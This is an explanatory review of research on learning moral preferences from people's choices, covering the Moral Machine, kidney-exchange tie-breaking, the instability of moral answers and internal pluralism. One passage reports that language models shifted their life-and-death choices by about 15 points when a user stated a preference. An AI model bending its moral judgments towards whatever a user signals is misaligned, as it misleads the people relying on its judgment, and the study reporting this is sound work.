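| | Weight on youth | Weight on crossing legally | Child's score minus adult's | Chance of sparing the child |
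|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 84% |
| Ben | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 84% |
| Carla | 0 | 1.5 | −1.5 | 7% |
| Averaged model | 1.0 | 0.83 | 0.17 | 57% |

The car spares the child, as two of the three voters would want. But the averaged model describes someone who is almost indifferent, and none of the voters is. Three people who all leaned slightly towards the child would have produced the same numbers, so you can't tell from the averaged model that one voter strongly objects. Carla's view that age is irrelevant is also lost, because the averaged model gives youth more weight than anything else.

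If Carla's weight on crossing legally were 2.5, the average would change enough that the car would hit the child, even though two out of three voters would still spare the child. The larger weight would not necessarily mean that Carla cared more, because the model infers the size of a person's weights from how consistently she chooses. Someone who applies one rule mechanically therefore has more influence than someone who is torn.

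Noothigattu and colleagues tested how often averaging changes the outcome. In 3,000 test dilemmas, they compared the averaged model's choice with the winner of a Borda count over rankings sampled from the individual models. The two agreed 98.2% of the time with two options and 95.1% with ten. Reversals like the one Carla could cause therefore seem rare in these data. Hidden minorities may still be common, because they don't change the winner.

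These percentages compare results that both come from models of the voters, so they do not measure how well the system predicts people's votes. The individual models are probably poor. Each has 23 weights, but users answered only about 14 dilemmas on average, so many different sets of weights will usually fit all of a person's answers. In a simulation with 20 features and five options, models fitted to 30 answers per voter led to the right collective choice only 74.6% of the time. Noothigattu and colleagues expect much of the error to cancel out across voters. They also point to a later project in which a few dozen people involved with a food charity in Pittsburgh compared options for where donations should go. Many of them answered up to 100 questions, and the resulting models predicted their answers with roughly 90% accuracy.

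### Learning from few answers

Kim, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2018), in *A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making*, tried to get more out of each person's answers. They replaced the individual character types with 18 more abstract features, such as "young", "female" and "doctor". A girl counts as both young and female, so a choice about a boy helps to predict a choice about a girl. They also used a hierarchical Bayesian model, which learns about a group and its members at the same time:

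weights of person i ~ Normal(group's average weights, Σ)

The matrix Σ records how much members differ on each feature and which weights tend to go together. For example, if people who value babies highly also value pregnant women highly, the model can estimate someone's weight on pregnancy from her choices about babies.

A simplified example with two types of people shows how information about the group helps. Suppose 95% of a group tend to spare the young, 5% tend to spare the old, and everyone follows their own tendency 80% of the time. A new user spares an old man over a boy. A learner that had no information about the group and started at 50% would now put the probability that she favours the young at 20%. A learner with that information would put it at 83%, treating her choice as a probable slip, and would usually be right. But if she does favour the old, the same information slows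 the learner's correction. The probability is still 54% after a second such choice and falls to 23% after a third. A session contains only two dilemmas that focus on age, so the learner could finish it still estimating that she probably agrees with the majority.

Kim and colleagues compared their hierarchical model with three simpler ones, using samples of 4 to 128 users. Each model learned from eight of a user's answers and predicted the other five. The first simpler model gave everybody the same weights on the character types, the second gave everybody the same weights on the abstract features, and the third gave each user individual weights but ignored the group. The hierarchical model predicted best and kept improving as the number of users grew. The model that ignored the group did not improve, because it could not use other people's answers. Abstract features, individual weights and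 the group structure each improved the hierarchical model's predictions.

The 1,727 American users in the data also took longer over dilemmas where the model's predicted chance of swerving was close to 50%. Kim and colleagues consider this evidence that the model captures how people resolve moral dilemmas. The result suggests that the model can identify which cases people find hard, but people might hesitate for many reasons.

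*Moral Machine* users could answer without weighing one consideration against another. Awad and colleagues point out that someone could decide that the car should always go straight on. Kim's model would predict this person's choices well by giving a large weight to not swerving, but it would wrongly treat the rule as a preference that enough lives could outweigh. *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* (2019) similarly objects to assuming that respondents maximise utility, since they may base their choices on something else.

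### Choices that people disown

Users had to choose one group, so they could not say that a characteristic such as sex should carry no weight. In *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, Bigman and Gray (2020) asked 2,352 people in the United States and Britain how self-driving cars should be programmed, and gave a random half the additional option of treating both groups equally. When the choice was between men and women, 87.7% of those without this option chose to save women, while 97.9% of those with it chose equal treatment. Equal treatment was the most popular answer to every question except whether to save more lives or fewer.

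In their reply, Awad and colleagues objected that the first two options mentioned killing, while the third mentioned only treating lives equally. They suggested that "indiscriminately kill children and elderly people" would describe the third option just as accurately and be much less attractive. Bigman and Gray had also tried a more neutral wording, in which the car decides whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features. This reduced support for equality by 16 to 27 percentage points on half the questions, but 92.6% still wanted the car to ignore sex and 84.7% wanted it to ignore status.

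Awad and colleagues also reported unpublished data from the Moral Machine itself. After a session, users could move a slider for each factor to state how much it should matter, with the midpoint meaning not at all. The settings of 585,531 users confirmed the strong preferences for humans, more lives, the young and legal crossers. For sex and fitness, the most common setting was the midpoint, which the researchers consider consistent with the weak effects they had found. The settings clearly conflicted with people's choices only on status, where the choices had favoured executives over homeless people but the settings favoured equality. Awad and colleagues acknowledge that the choices may reveal a bias that users would not want a car to act on.

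Each slider started at the site's estimate of that user's preference, so the slider data are not independent of the choices. The starting position may have pulled people towards what they had already chosen, which makes the disagreement about status more convincing and the agreement about age less so. About 80% of Bigman and Gray's participants wanted cars to treat children and elderly people equally, so it is unclear whether people would endorse the preference for the young as a policy.

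The result on status is a serious problem for a system meant to learn moral values. People were asked what the car *should* do, which sounds like a moral question, yet their answers included a preference that many of them rejected when given the option. They resemble the driver who speeds past the school and thinks it wrong. Noothigattu and colleagues built a system with separate weights for executives and homeless people, so it would learn this bias too. They accept that the choice of features is contentious. A designer could delete the weights for sex and status, but that decision would come from the designer's morals and not from the votes. *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* makes a similar point about race. The Moral Machine left race out, which was itself an ethical choice, so the data are not a neutral record of the culture's values.

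### Who voted, and on what

Users chose to visit the site, and they were not typical of their countries. Among the roughly 586,000 who gave their details, 27% were women, and most were in their twenties or thirties and had been to college. When Awad and colleagues reweighted the American users to match the population by age, sex, income and education, only one effect, the small preference for pedestrians over passengers, changed in direction or rank. That is reassuring about those four characteristics, but reweighting by them cannot correct for others, such as an interest in technology. The researchers argue their users resemble the people most likely to adopt driverless cars early, but pedestrians have at least as much at stake as passengers, whether or not they like the technology. In the manuscript version of the paper, the researchers hope governments will go on to organise inclusive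 public consultations.

The dilemmas are also unrealistic. They specify exactly who everyone is and who will die, whereas a real car would have to act on uncertain estimates. Awad and colleagues say they needed this simplification to keep the project manageable, and that more ordinary decisions involve dividing up risks. The learned weights offer little help with those decisions, because someone who would save one child over one adult may not think a car should drive closer to adults than to children on every trip. Awad and colleagues also write that preferences may change once cars start making such decisions and people die as a result.

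Noothigattu and colleagues recognise that voters may be poorly informed or answer too quickly, and expect averaging to remove most of this noise. Averaging probably would remove the effect of careless answers, but not a bias that most voters share, however many people voted. The preference for high-status characters may be such a bias.

### From the most common choice to the right one

*Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* (2022) reports that Edmond Awad described the experiment's original purpose as purely descriptive, and contrasts this with a proposal he co-authored to automate decisions using its data. Noothigattu and colleagues defend that proposal on practical grounds. Because ethicists have argued for centuries without agreeing on the correct principles, and a car with failed brakes will do something regardless, Noothigattu and colleagues would fall back on society's collective opinion.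 They would do so only when every technical way of avoiding the crash has failed and the law does not settle the matter, and they would add ethical principles as people come to agree on them. They call the resulting decisions arguably "credible", but *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* points out that a credible decision is not necessarily an ethical one.

Germany's ethics commission on automated driving had already issued rules in 2017 that prohibit any distinction between potential victims based on personal features such as age. The ban on considering age conflicts with one of the strongest preferences in the Moral Machine data. Awad and colleagues say that policymakers need not follow public opinion, but that those who refuse to give children special status should be ready to explain why and should expect a backlash when a car kills a child.

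This use of the data is reasonable and requires only an accurate description of what people think. Putting the averaged weights in a car also requires the claim that the average ought to decide. Carla could accept that the model had counted her vote correctly and still deny that two other people's votes make it right to hit her at a green light.

### Language models and the human average

Researchers now also use the Moral Machine results to compare language models with people. *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (Takemoto, 2026) tested 75 model configurations, including versions of Llama, Qwen, DeepSeek, GPT and Claude, on up to 10,000 dilemmas each. Takemoto calculated the same nine effects for each model and measured its distance from the human results by squaring the nine differences, adding them up and taking the square root.

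Larger models tended to be closer to the human average. A tenfold increase in parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, was associated with a 21% reduction in distance. At that rate, halving the distance would take a model about a thousand times larger. Size accounted for half of the variation between models. Models that reason at length before answering were also closer, especially among the smaller ones. Nearly all the models were released in 2024 or 2025, and the sizes of the GPT and Claude models are estimates, so the trend may not hold for the newest systems.

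The measure does not support Takemoto's interpretation of closeness to the human average as better moral judgment. A model that ignored social status, as most users said a car should, would be further from the human average on that factor than one that reproduced their bias. The measure can also penalise a model for agreeing with the majority. A model that spared the younger group in every age dilemma would have an age effect of 1, which is 0.51 away from the human figure of 0.49. A model that ignored age would have an effect of 0 and be only 0.49 away. The human figure is moderate at least partly because people disagree, and a single model can match it only by sparing the young in some dilemmas and the old in others.

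Closeness does show that a model's choices reproduce the overall pattern of a very large survey, which could help predict public reactions. It is weaker evidence about any individual operator, who may be like Carla. The survey results have also been public since 2018, so some models may have learned them from their training text.

A model's score may also depend heavily on the prompt. In *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs*, Blandfort, Karayil and colleagues (2026) asked models from five families to choose which of two groups to save from death. The dilemmas covered some of the same factors as the Moral Machine, including age and sex, but were not taken from it. Adding a short cue, such as a user saying whom she would prefer to save, shifted the models' choices by 15 percentage points on average, compared with 1.1 points when the researchers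 repeated the question unchanged. Nearly a fifth of the statistically significant shifts went in the opposite direction to the cue. A model that is close to the human average on dilemmas without cues could therefore be far from it when a user states a preference.

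## Learning who should get a kidney

Researchers mainly at Duke University have studied how to decide which of two patients should receive a kidney. Hospitals do face this decision, whereas the kind of crash in the Moral Machine hardly ever happens. The researchers first used the public's answers to build a working algorithm. Later they asked the same people the same questions on different days, and many gave different answers.

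### Breaking ties in a kidney exchange

Some patients have a friend or relative who is willing to give them a kidney but is medically incompatible. A kidney exchange matches these pairs so that each donor's kidney goes to another pair's patient. Finding the best set of swaps is a hard computing problem, and exchanges in the United States, Britain and the Netherlands use algorithms to solve it. Committees usually decide how much priority each patient gets. Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020), in *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, tried to learn these priorities from the public.

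They first asked 100 people recruited online to name four patient attributes that a policy for allocating kidneys "morally ought to take into account" and four that it morally ought not to. Eighty answers favoured using age and 10 opposed it. Answers favoured using aspects of health that people can control, such as diet and drug use, by 53 to 5, and other aspects of health by 44 to 9. The researchers kept these three attributes and dropped the rest, including whether the patient has dependents (18 to 5) and whether the patient has a criminal record (9 to 4).

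This survey separated moral considerations from others. The Moral Machine's designers had chosen its factors, and so collected votes on sex and social status that many people would rather not have cast. Here the public chose the factors, and race did not reach the next stage because most people did not find it acceptable. The method is rough, though, because the instructions mentioned age as an example, which probably led more people to list it. Someone who didn't think of criminal records while listing four attributes might also have called them relevant if asked directly.

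The researchers then gave each attribute two possible values, which made eight patient profiles, and asked each of 289 other people to choose between the profiles in all 28 possible pairs. They used a Bradley-Terry model to turn the answers into scores.

| Age | Alcohol before diagnosis | Other major health problems | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1 drink a month | None | 1.000 |
| 30 | 1 drink a month | Skin cancer in remission | 0.236 |
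| 30 | 5 drinks a day | None | 0.103 |
| 70 | 1 drink a month | None | 0.070 |
| 30 | 5 drinks a day | Skin cancer in remission | 0.036 |
| 70 | 1 drink a month | Skin cancer in remission | 0.024 |
| 70 | 5 drinks a day | None | 0.011 |
| 70 | 5 drinks a day | Skin cancer in remission | 0.003 |

With scores in this form, the chance that a randomly chosen respondent picks patient A over patient B is:

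P(A chosen over B) = score of A / (score of A + score of B)

Between a 30-year-old who had five drinks a day and a 70-year-old who had one a month, both otherwise healthy, the model gives the younger patient a 0.103/(0.103 + 0.070), or about 60%, chance of being chosen.

The algorithm uses the scores only to break ties. It first finds the largest number of transplants the exchange can arrange. Among the sets of swaps that reach this number, it then picks the one whose patients have the highest total score. Suppose one patient has type A blood and a type B donor, while two others have type B blood and type A donors. The first patient can swap with only one of the other two, so one must go without. If those two are the young drinker and the old abstainer, the algorithm will pick the young drinker every time, even though the model's estimate is that four people in ten would disagree.

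Freedman and colleagues never let a high score outweigh an extra transplant, because they had not asked anyone to choose between, say, two patients of one kind and three of another. This was wise, because the large gap between the top profile's score of 1 and the second's 0.236 shows only that respondents rarely chose the second over the first. Treating the scores as measures of importance would imply that saving one patient with the top profile matters more than saving four with the second, since 4 × 0.236 is less than 1.

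The team compared this algorithm with the ordinary one, which breaks ties arbitrarily, in 20 simulations of five years each. Both matched about 62% of pairs overall. The ordinary algorithm matched every profile at about that rate, while the new one matched patients with the top profile nearly twice as often as those with the bottom one. Nearly all of the difference was among pairs that are hard to match because the patient has type O blood or the donor has type AB. Replacing the scores with evenly spaced ones from 1 down to 0.993, in the same order, changed almost nothing, so for this purpose the model only had to rank the eight profiles correctly.

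Freedman and colleagues present the system as a proof of concept and say that a real exchange would need to involve patients, donors and surgeons. They mention that people's moral judgments are inconsistent but leave that problem for later.

### How people say they decide

Eight profiles are few enough for each to have its own score. With more features, there are too many possible patients to score individually, so researchers usually give each feature a weight and add up the weighted values, as Noothigattu and colleagues did for the Moral Machine. To find out whether people think this way, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues interviewed 20 Americans for *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025). Each imagined sitting on a hospital committee, said which features of a patient should count, and then talked through three choices, each between two patients.

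Ten of the 20 interviewees used thresholds or other non-linear rules. Some cared whether a patient had any dependents but not how many. One explained that when a parent dies leaving one child or two, "the suffering is enormous in both situations." A weighted sum can't express this, because it makes the second child count as much as the first. Others counted time on the waiting list only once it reached about five years. The interviewers had told them that patients on dialysis live for 5 to 10 years on average. For some, the importance of one feature depended on another. For example, dependents mattered only if they were young.

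When a choice was hard, people simplified it in different ways. Some decided by the one feature they thought most important, while others counted the features in each patient's favour. One person gave patient A three points (for dependents, years of life gained and normal weight) and patient B two (for working hours and time on the waiting list).

Four people changed their minds during the interview. One first said that the hours a patient could work after the transplant shouldn't matter, but then used them as a sign of how good the patient's life would be. Two others revised their views on dependents when asked for their reasons. Six people said they were unsure of their judgments, and some said that more information about the patients might change their answers.

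In the interviews, several people counted heavy drinking against a patient because it suggested that he might not look after the new kidney. Others counted it against him because he had been warned and was partly to blame for his illness. These are different moral values. If the patient has since stopped drinking, only the second group would still have much reason to hold his past against him. But a model fitted to choices that describe his drinking only as "five drinks a day" would assign drinking the same negative weight for both groups.

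Keswani and colleagues acknowledge that interview evidence can be unreliable, because people may not know how they decide and may leave out considerations that influenced them. The interviews also gave some support to weighted sums. When the interviewers described five ways of deciding, many participants said that giving weights to features and adding them up was closest to their own, although none could say exactly what the weights were.

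### Asking the same question again

Two of the three choices in the interviews came from an earlier experiment in which many people had contradicted themselves. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (*On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, 2024) asked people to choose between kidney patients in ten sessions over two weeks. Each session had 60 comparisons, and six of them appeared in every session with the patients and features in a different order. The researchers analysed responses from 19 people in a first study and 52 in a second.

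In the second study, people hardly ever changed their answers to the three easy comparisons, but on the three contested ones they departed from their usual choice 12–14% of the time. Only five of the 52 people answered all six consistently throughout. Carelessness doesn't seem to be the main reason, since people took longer over the answers that departed from their usual choice. They could also go back after each choice, and on the repeated comparisons they did so less than 2% of the time.

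Boerstler and colleagues also fitted a separate model to each session and checked how often the models agreed about new pairs of patients. Two models of the same person agreed 80% of the time on average, while models of two different people agreed 73% of the time. The researchers ran the same test on an imaginary participant who followed fixed rules without error, and models of that participant agreed 89% of the time. So about half of the gap between 80% and perfect agreement comes from fitting a model to 60 answers. The remaining nine points reflect real inconsistency, which could mean that people changed how they decide, as the researchers suggest, or that they have fixed values but sometimes slip.

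### Four hundred people over several days

Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, repeated the experiment on a larger scale. Of the 1,410 participants, 404 completed at least three of the five sessions and passed the attention checks, and 132 of these completed all five. Sessions were about two days apart on average. Patients now had eight features: child dependents, years of life gained, alcohol, violent crimes, obesity, expected working hours, years on the waiting list and the chance of rejecting the kidney.

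Each session again had 60 comparisons. Six scenarios, designed to vary in difficulty, appeared twice in every session. In two, seven features favoured one patient and one favoured the other. In another two, each patient had two advantages and they were otherwise equal. In the last two, each patient had four advantages.

On average, people departed from their usual answer between 6% and 20% of the time, depending on the scenario. Someone who tossed a coin each time would score between 34% and 38%, not 50%, because they would usually get a few more of one side than the other. On the hardest scenarios, people were therefore roughly halfway between perfect consistency and tossing a coin. The measure understates the risk of asking only once. If someone chooses patient A eight times out of ten, her score is 20%, but two of her answers picked at random will disagree 36% of the time.

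People were less consistent when their other answers implied that the two patients were nearly equal. They were also less consistent if they used many features or took longer to decide. Keswani and colleagues conclude that the changes in people's answers are not just random noise. The lower consistency in close cases is weak evidence for this, because the Bradley-Terry model predicts it even for someone whose values never change. Such a person picks patient A 95% of the time if A's score is 3 points higher than B's, but only 62% of the time if it is half a point higher, so she contradicts herself more often when the scores are close.

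To look for changes in how people decide, the researchers fitted a model to each session and measured how well a person's models agreed about 10,000 random pairs of patients, correcting for chance:

stability = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

If two models agree on 80% of pairs and chance would produce 50%, their stability is 0.6. Stability was lower when the two sessions were further apart, though the correlation was weak (−0.12). The researchers then split people at the median on each measure, which gave four groups.

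| Answers to repeated scenarios | Models from different sessions | People | What happened over time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | Stable | 147 | Relied on few features, and increasingly on the most important one |
| Stable | Unstable | 49 | Did the same, starting from more features |
| Unstable | Stable | 55 | Used many features and changed little |
| Unstable | Unstable | 153 | Used many features, whose importance kept shifting |

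The last row needs some caution. The researchers report a correlation of 0.74 between session number and the shift in importance for this group, but they measured that shift as a running total of each session's changes, which could only go up.

### What instability does to a trained model

Keswani and colleagues trained a separate neural network on each person's answers and tested it on answers left out of training. The networks' error rate was 16 percentage points higher for the group that was unstable on both measures than for the group that was stable on both. The gap was 5 points for GPT-2, an early language model, when it was fine-tuned on everyone's answers together, but GPT-2 was less accurate than the individual networks for all four groups.

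Some of this gap is unavoidable and is weak evidence of whether the networks learned people's values. If someone departs from her usual answer at random 20% of the time, even a system that had learned her values perfectly would mispredict 20% of her answers.

The trend over time is more informative. When the researchers trained a network on one session and tested it on later ones, its errors for the most unstable group increased as the test questions got further from the training session. The increase was statistically significant for three of the four training sessions and nearly so for the other. Random slips at a constant rate would make the network equally inaccurate throughout, so something about these people's choices must have changed.

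### Moral learning, fatigue or chance

It is much harder to say what changed. Suppose that on Monday a participant gives the kidney to a mother of two. On Friday the participant sees the same pair and chooses the other patient, who has no children but would gain ten more years of life. She may have thought about it and decided that favouring parents is unfair, as some interviewees believed. She may have been tired on Friday and looked only at the years gained. Or she may have found the two patients almost equal on both days and picked one because she had to.

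An AI system meant to serve her should follow Friday's answer if she learned something, follow Monday's if she was tired, and treat neither as a firm view if the patients were nearly equal to her. But the record is the same in all three cases. Armstrong and Mindermann's driver posed the same problem, since her behaviour fitted several explanations that implied different ways to help her.

The 196 people who gave stable answers illustrate this on a larger scale. They came to rely more heavily on their most important feature. Keswani and colleagues point out that this could have happened because people tired of weighing eight features at a time, or because they began without a settled view and worked out what mattered to them by making choices. The first explanation favours training on early answers and the second on late ones. The researchers call this ambiguity a fundamental limitation of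 learning from choices, and think systems will need to ask people for their reasons.

Each scenario appeared twice in a session of about 22 minutes, so one could compare how often people changed their answers within a session and between sessions. Keswani and colleagues do not report this comparison. Slips and near-ties should produce about as many changes within a session as across several days, while a change of values should mostly show up between days. But the comparison could only separate lasting changes from momentary ones. Someone who gets bored with the study over a week would also change her answers between days, even if her values stayed the same.

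Knowing people's reasons would help, but their accounts of their own priorities did not always match their choices. Participants who finished all five sessions rated how much each feature had influenced them. The ratings matched the choices least well in the two groups with the most stable answers, because these people named more features than they seemed to use. They may have been describing how they thought people should decide, in which case their ratings might be a better guide to their moral values than their choices.

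How much this matters depends on what the system is for. Freedman's algorithm needs only the average ranking of eight profiles. Random slips by 289 people would mostly cancel out, pulling a 60–40 split towards 50–50 without reversing it. But if most people came to care less about drinking after a few days' thought, averaging would not correct for that, and the ranking might change within a week. An assistant that serves one doctor can't average across many people, so even her random slips could mislead it.

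### Remedies that need a diagnosis

Engineers already have methods for handling answers that change. Methods that give more weight to recent answers suit a person who is learning, while methods that tolerate random errors suit a person who sometimes makes mistakes. Keswani and colleagues note that choosing between them requires knowing why the person's answers changed.

Near-ties are the easiest cause to deal with, because a system can stop forcing people to choose. *Indecision Modeling* (2020) studied people choosing between kidney patients who differed in age, alcohol consumption and number of young dependents, and set out to model indecision as well as strict preferences. Boerstler and colleagues add that the decision still matters to both patients when the person choosing is indifferent.

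### Building rules of thumb into the model

One of the interviewees worried that AI systems "don't think like a human" and might rank priorities differently. Cousins, Keswani and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment*, responded by designing a model around the rules that people had described. It works in two steps. First it "edits" each feature, for example by ignoring it or by reducing it to a yes or no. Then it adds up the edited values and compares the totals:

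P(A chosen over B) = σ(h₁(A₁) + h₂(A₂) + … − h₁(B₁) − h₂(B₂) − …)

Here A₁ is patient A's value on the first feature, h₁ is the editing rule for that feature, and σ turns the difference into a probability, usually by the Bradley-Terry formula. In an ordinary weighted sum, h₁ multiplies the feature by a fixed weight. Cousins and colleagues let h₁ be any curve that never switches between rising and falling, and fit a separate set of curves to each person.

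Suppose the first feature is the number of dependents and each one adds a point. A patient with one dependent is then chosen over an otherwise identical patient with none 73% of the time, and a patient with two is chosen over a patient with one, also 73% of the time. If the curve instead rises by one point from zero to one dependent and is flat after that, one dependent is still chosen over none 73% of the time, but two are chosen over one only 50% of the time. This second curve matches the view of the interviewee who wouldn't weigh one child's suffering against two children's.

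The researchers derive the formula from a few assumptions. The order in which the patients appear should make no difference. The chance of choosing A over C should follow from the chances of choosing A over B and B over C. If two features change at once, their joint effect should follow from the effect of each change on its own. These assumptions, together with a technical condition, imply that a person's choices fit the formula for some set of curves. A looser version of the third assumption allows one feature to alter the curves for the others.

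Cousins and colleagues tested the model on 55 participants from the two studies by Boerstler and colleagues. It predicted 90% of choices in both. Logistic regression, which uses an ordinary weighted sum, predicted 90% in one and 89% in the other. The gap was wider on simulated people programmed to use rules of thumb, where the model predicted 89% of choices and logistic regression predicted 85%. A standard model that also fits curves reached 88%.

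The main benefit is that people can read the result. For one participant, the fitted curves show that past crimes hardly mattered, that having any dependents mattered much more than how many, and that years of life gained counted only for patients with no dependents. Logistic regression also showed that crimes were unimportant, but it did not show the other two patterns. The new model was right 78% of the time for this person, and logistic regression was right 76% of the time. This difference is well within the margin of error.

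The two models predict real people's choices about equally well, so accuracy can't show which is closer to how people think. The case for the curves rests mostly on the interviews, and the researchers did not ask this participant whether the curves described her reasoning. Readable curves would at least make it possible to ask people this, and to let them correct a learned model.

The fitted version also leaves out some of the rules that people reported. One interviewee ignored a two-year gap on the waiting list because it was small. The model can't represent this rule about the gap between patients, because it applies a curve to each patient's waiting time separately. If a two-year gap never counted, the curve would have to be flat from year 1 to year 3, from year 3 to year 5 and so on, so a ten-year gap wouldn't count either. Each person also has one fixed set of curves, so the model describes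 someone whose values stay the same and does not help to distinguish moral learning from fatigue.

### Choosing the next question

Few operators would sit through 300 comparisons. Active learning is meant to reduce the number by using a person's earlier answers to choose the next question, usually one whose answer is hard for the system to predict. In *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2024) tested whether active learning still works when people are inconsistent. They compared two active learning methods with randomly chosen questions, using simulated people who answered up to 50 comparisons.

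Close calls are the hardest answers to predict, and they reveal the most about where a person draws the line. Boerstler and colleagues found that they are also the least stable answers, which is a reason to worry about relying on them. But in the simulations where people had fixed values and slipped more often on close calls, one of the two methods still learned faster than asking random questions. That method uses Bayesian probabilities to pick the most informative question.

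Choosing questions carefully lost this advantage when the weights varied from one question to the next. It also helped little when the system was wrong about how people decide, for example when the system assumed a weighted sum but the simulated person followed if-then rules like those in the interviews. When errors of this kind were large, it worked about as well as choosing questions at random.

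The simulations also included people whose values changed partway through. Some narrowed their attention to one feature, some took more features into account, and some started again with new weights. With five features, the Bayesian method usually overtook random questions again within 10 to 20 answers of the change. With ten features and a change after 20 or 30 answers, both active methods often did no better than random questions, and sometimes did worse, because their questions were still based on the person's old values.

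No real people took part, so we don't know which of these simulations real people resemble. Keswani and colleagues suggest that a system could discard a person's first answers, or give them less weight, if it knew her early preferences were unstable. This would help if she was still making up her mind, but if she was growing tired, it would discard or discount her most careful answers.

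## When one person's moral priorities conflict

Someone who gives the kidney to one patient on Monday and to the other on Friday may have two moral priorities that favour different patients, and no settled view about which should come first. The models fitted to kidney choices allow for slips, but for each person choosing, they still give each patient a single score, so one patient normally scores higher. In *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, Flanigan and Si (2026) drop the assumption of a single score. "Internal pluralism" is the idea that one person judges by several priorities, each with its own authority, and may have no overall ranking that settles conflicts between them.

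They also change what the priorities apply to. An operator who wants a system to allocate kidneys needs a decision rule, which picks an outcome in every possible case. In their model, each priority therefore scores every rule as a whole, and each has a weight for its importance. One priority might favour rules that save the most lives, another rules that save the operator's relatives, and a third rules that share harm fairly between groups.

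### From whole rules to single cases

Researchers usually ask about one case at a time, so the operator has to work out what each of her priorities implies for that case. Flanigan and Si suppose that she compares two rules that differ in this case and agree in all others. For "save the most lives", one option is better by the same amount whatever the rules do in the other cases. They call such a priority perfectly separable. For other priorities, the comparison depends on what the rules do in the other cases. She isn't told this, so she has to combine the possibilities, for example by averaging over them.

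She then adds up the support for each option separately:

support for A = sum of (weight × advantage of A) over the priorities that favour A

support for B = sum of (weight × advantage of B) over the priorities that favour B

Flanigan and Si prove that this model reduces to a Bradley-Terry model under two conditions. Every priority must be perfectly separable, and she must always pick a side, with a probability that depends only on the difference between the two supports. They also prove the converse, that any set of Bradley-Terry scores corresponds to some set of separable priorities. They then drop one condition at a time.

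### A fair split that single cases cannot reveal

Suppose a hospital has four kidneys. For each one, it must choose between a patient from the north of the city and one from the south, and the northern patient has always waited slightly longer. Mina gives 90% weight to an even split between north and south and 10% to waiting time. Ruth cares only about waiting time.

| Kidneys to north and south | Score for even split | Score for waiting time | Mina's total | Ruth's total |
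|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 and 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.10 | 1 |
| 3 and 1 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.525 | 0.75 |
| 2 and 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.95 | 0.5 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.475 | 0.25 |
| 0 and 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Mina wants a rule that gives each side two kidneys, and Ruth wants one that gives all four to the north. A researcher asks each of them who should get the first kidney. There are eight ways to allocate the other three. Giving the first kidney to the north improves the split by 0.5 in the four cases where the north gets none or one of the others, and worsens it by 0.5 in the remaining four. These effects average to zero, so only waiting time influences Mina's answer, and she leans towards the north. The same happens with each of the other kidneys.

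Ruth also leans north every time, and more strongly than Mina. A learner can't use that difference to tell their values apart, because Mina's answers look exactly like those of someone who cares only about waiting time and answers more erratically than Ruth. The learner will therefore give all four kidneys to the north on behalf of either woman. Mina rates that rule at 0.10, close to the worst possible.

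Flanigan and Si prove that this happens whenever a priority is as evenly balanced as Mina's. Answers about single cases then give no information about its weight, regardless of the number of questions or the learning method. They show that this can happen with three familiar priorities: giving groups their proportional shares, helping whoever is worst off, and treating people alike when they differ only in a protected characteristic. One question about whole rules, such as whether the north should get all four kidneys or two, would distinguish Mina from Ruth.

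A less balanced priority does affect the answers, but a learner can easily misread it. Suppose there are two kidneys, and someone wants the north to get about 55% of them. She would most like each side to get one, but if both had to go to one side, she would choose the north. This second preference tilts her average towards the north in both questions, so a Bradley-Terry learner infers that she favours northern patients and gives them both kidneys. On Flanigan and Si's scale, where 0 is ideal, one each scores −0.005, both to the north −0.405 and both to the south −0.605.

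The proof about balanced priorities assumes that people treat every possible allocation of the other kidneys alike, and real people probably don't. If Mina expected northern patients to win most of the other cases, she would choose the south each time, and the learner would give the south all four kidneys. A researcher who knew what she expected could learn something from her answers, but a standard learner would still end up with a rule she dislikes. Flanigan and Si did not study how people fill in the missing cases.

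### Conflict and indifference

The other condition is that people always pick a side. Flanigan and Si distinguish two ways of being undecided. A person is conflicted when both options have strong support, as when she must decide whether a runaway trolley should hit her mother or 1,000 strangers. She is indifferent when neither option has much support, as when the choice is between hitting a plastic bag and an old sandwich.

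In their model, a person is indifferent when the total support falls below a threshold. She is conflicted when the total is high enough but the difference between the two supports, as a share of the total, falls below a second threshold. In the table, both thresholds are 0.25 and β is 10.

| Support for A | Support for B | Total | Difference as share of total | State | Bradley-Terry chance of choosing A |
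|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 67% | Prefers A | 98% |
| 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.85 | 6% | Conflicted | 62% |
| 0.06 | 0.01 | 0.07 | 71% | Indifferent | 62% |

The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference in support, so it treats the conflicted person and the indifferent one the same. An assistant should probably treat them differently. It could settle the indifferent person's case in whatever way is convenient, but it might do better to let the conflicted person decide for herself.

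Philosophers disagree about whether such conflicts can be impossible to resolve. Chang (1997), in *Incomparability and Practical Reason*, argues that things that have value are always comparable, and that there are more ways to compare them than people usually suppose. If she is right, someone who feels torn may not yet have found the right comparison. Flanigan and Si's model is compatible with this view, because it requires only that the person can't settle the matter when asked.

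### What people do when they can abstain

The best evidence from people comes from an older paper, *Indecision Modeling*, in which Duncan McElfresh and colleagues gave about 120 participants the same 15 choices between kidney patients. Half had to choose a patient, while the others could also answer "flip a coin", which they did 30% of the time. On one question, 54 of the 60 people who had to choose picked the same patient. Of the 62 who could flip a coin, 35 did so and only 22 picked that patient. If the coin-flippers had been indifferent, and people like them had chosen at random when forced, that patient would have received about 64% of the forced votes instead of the actual 90%.

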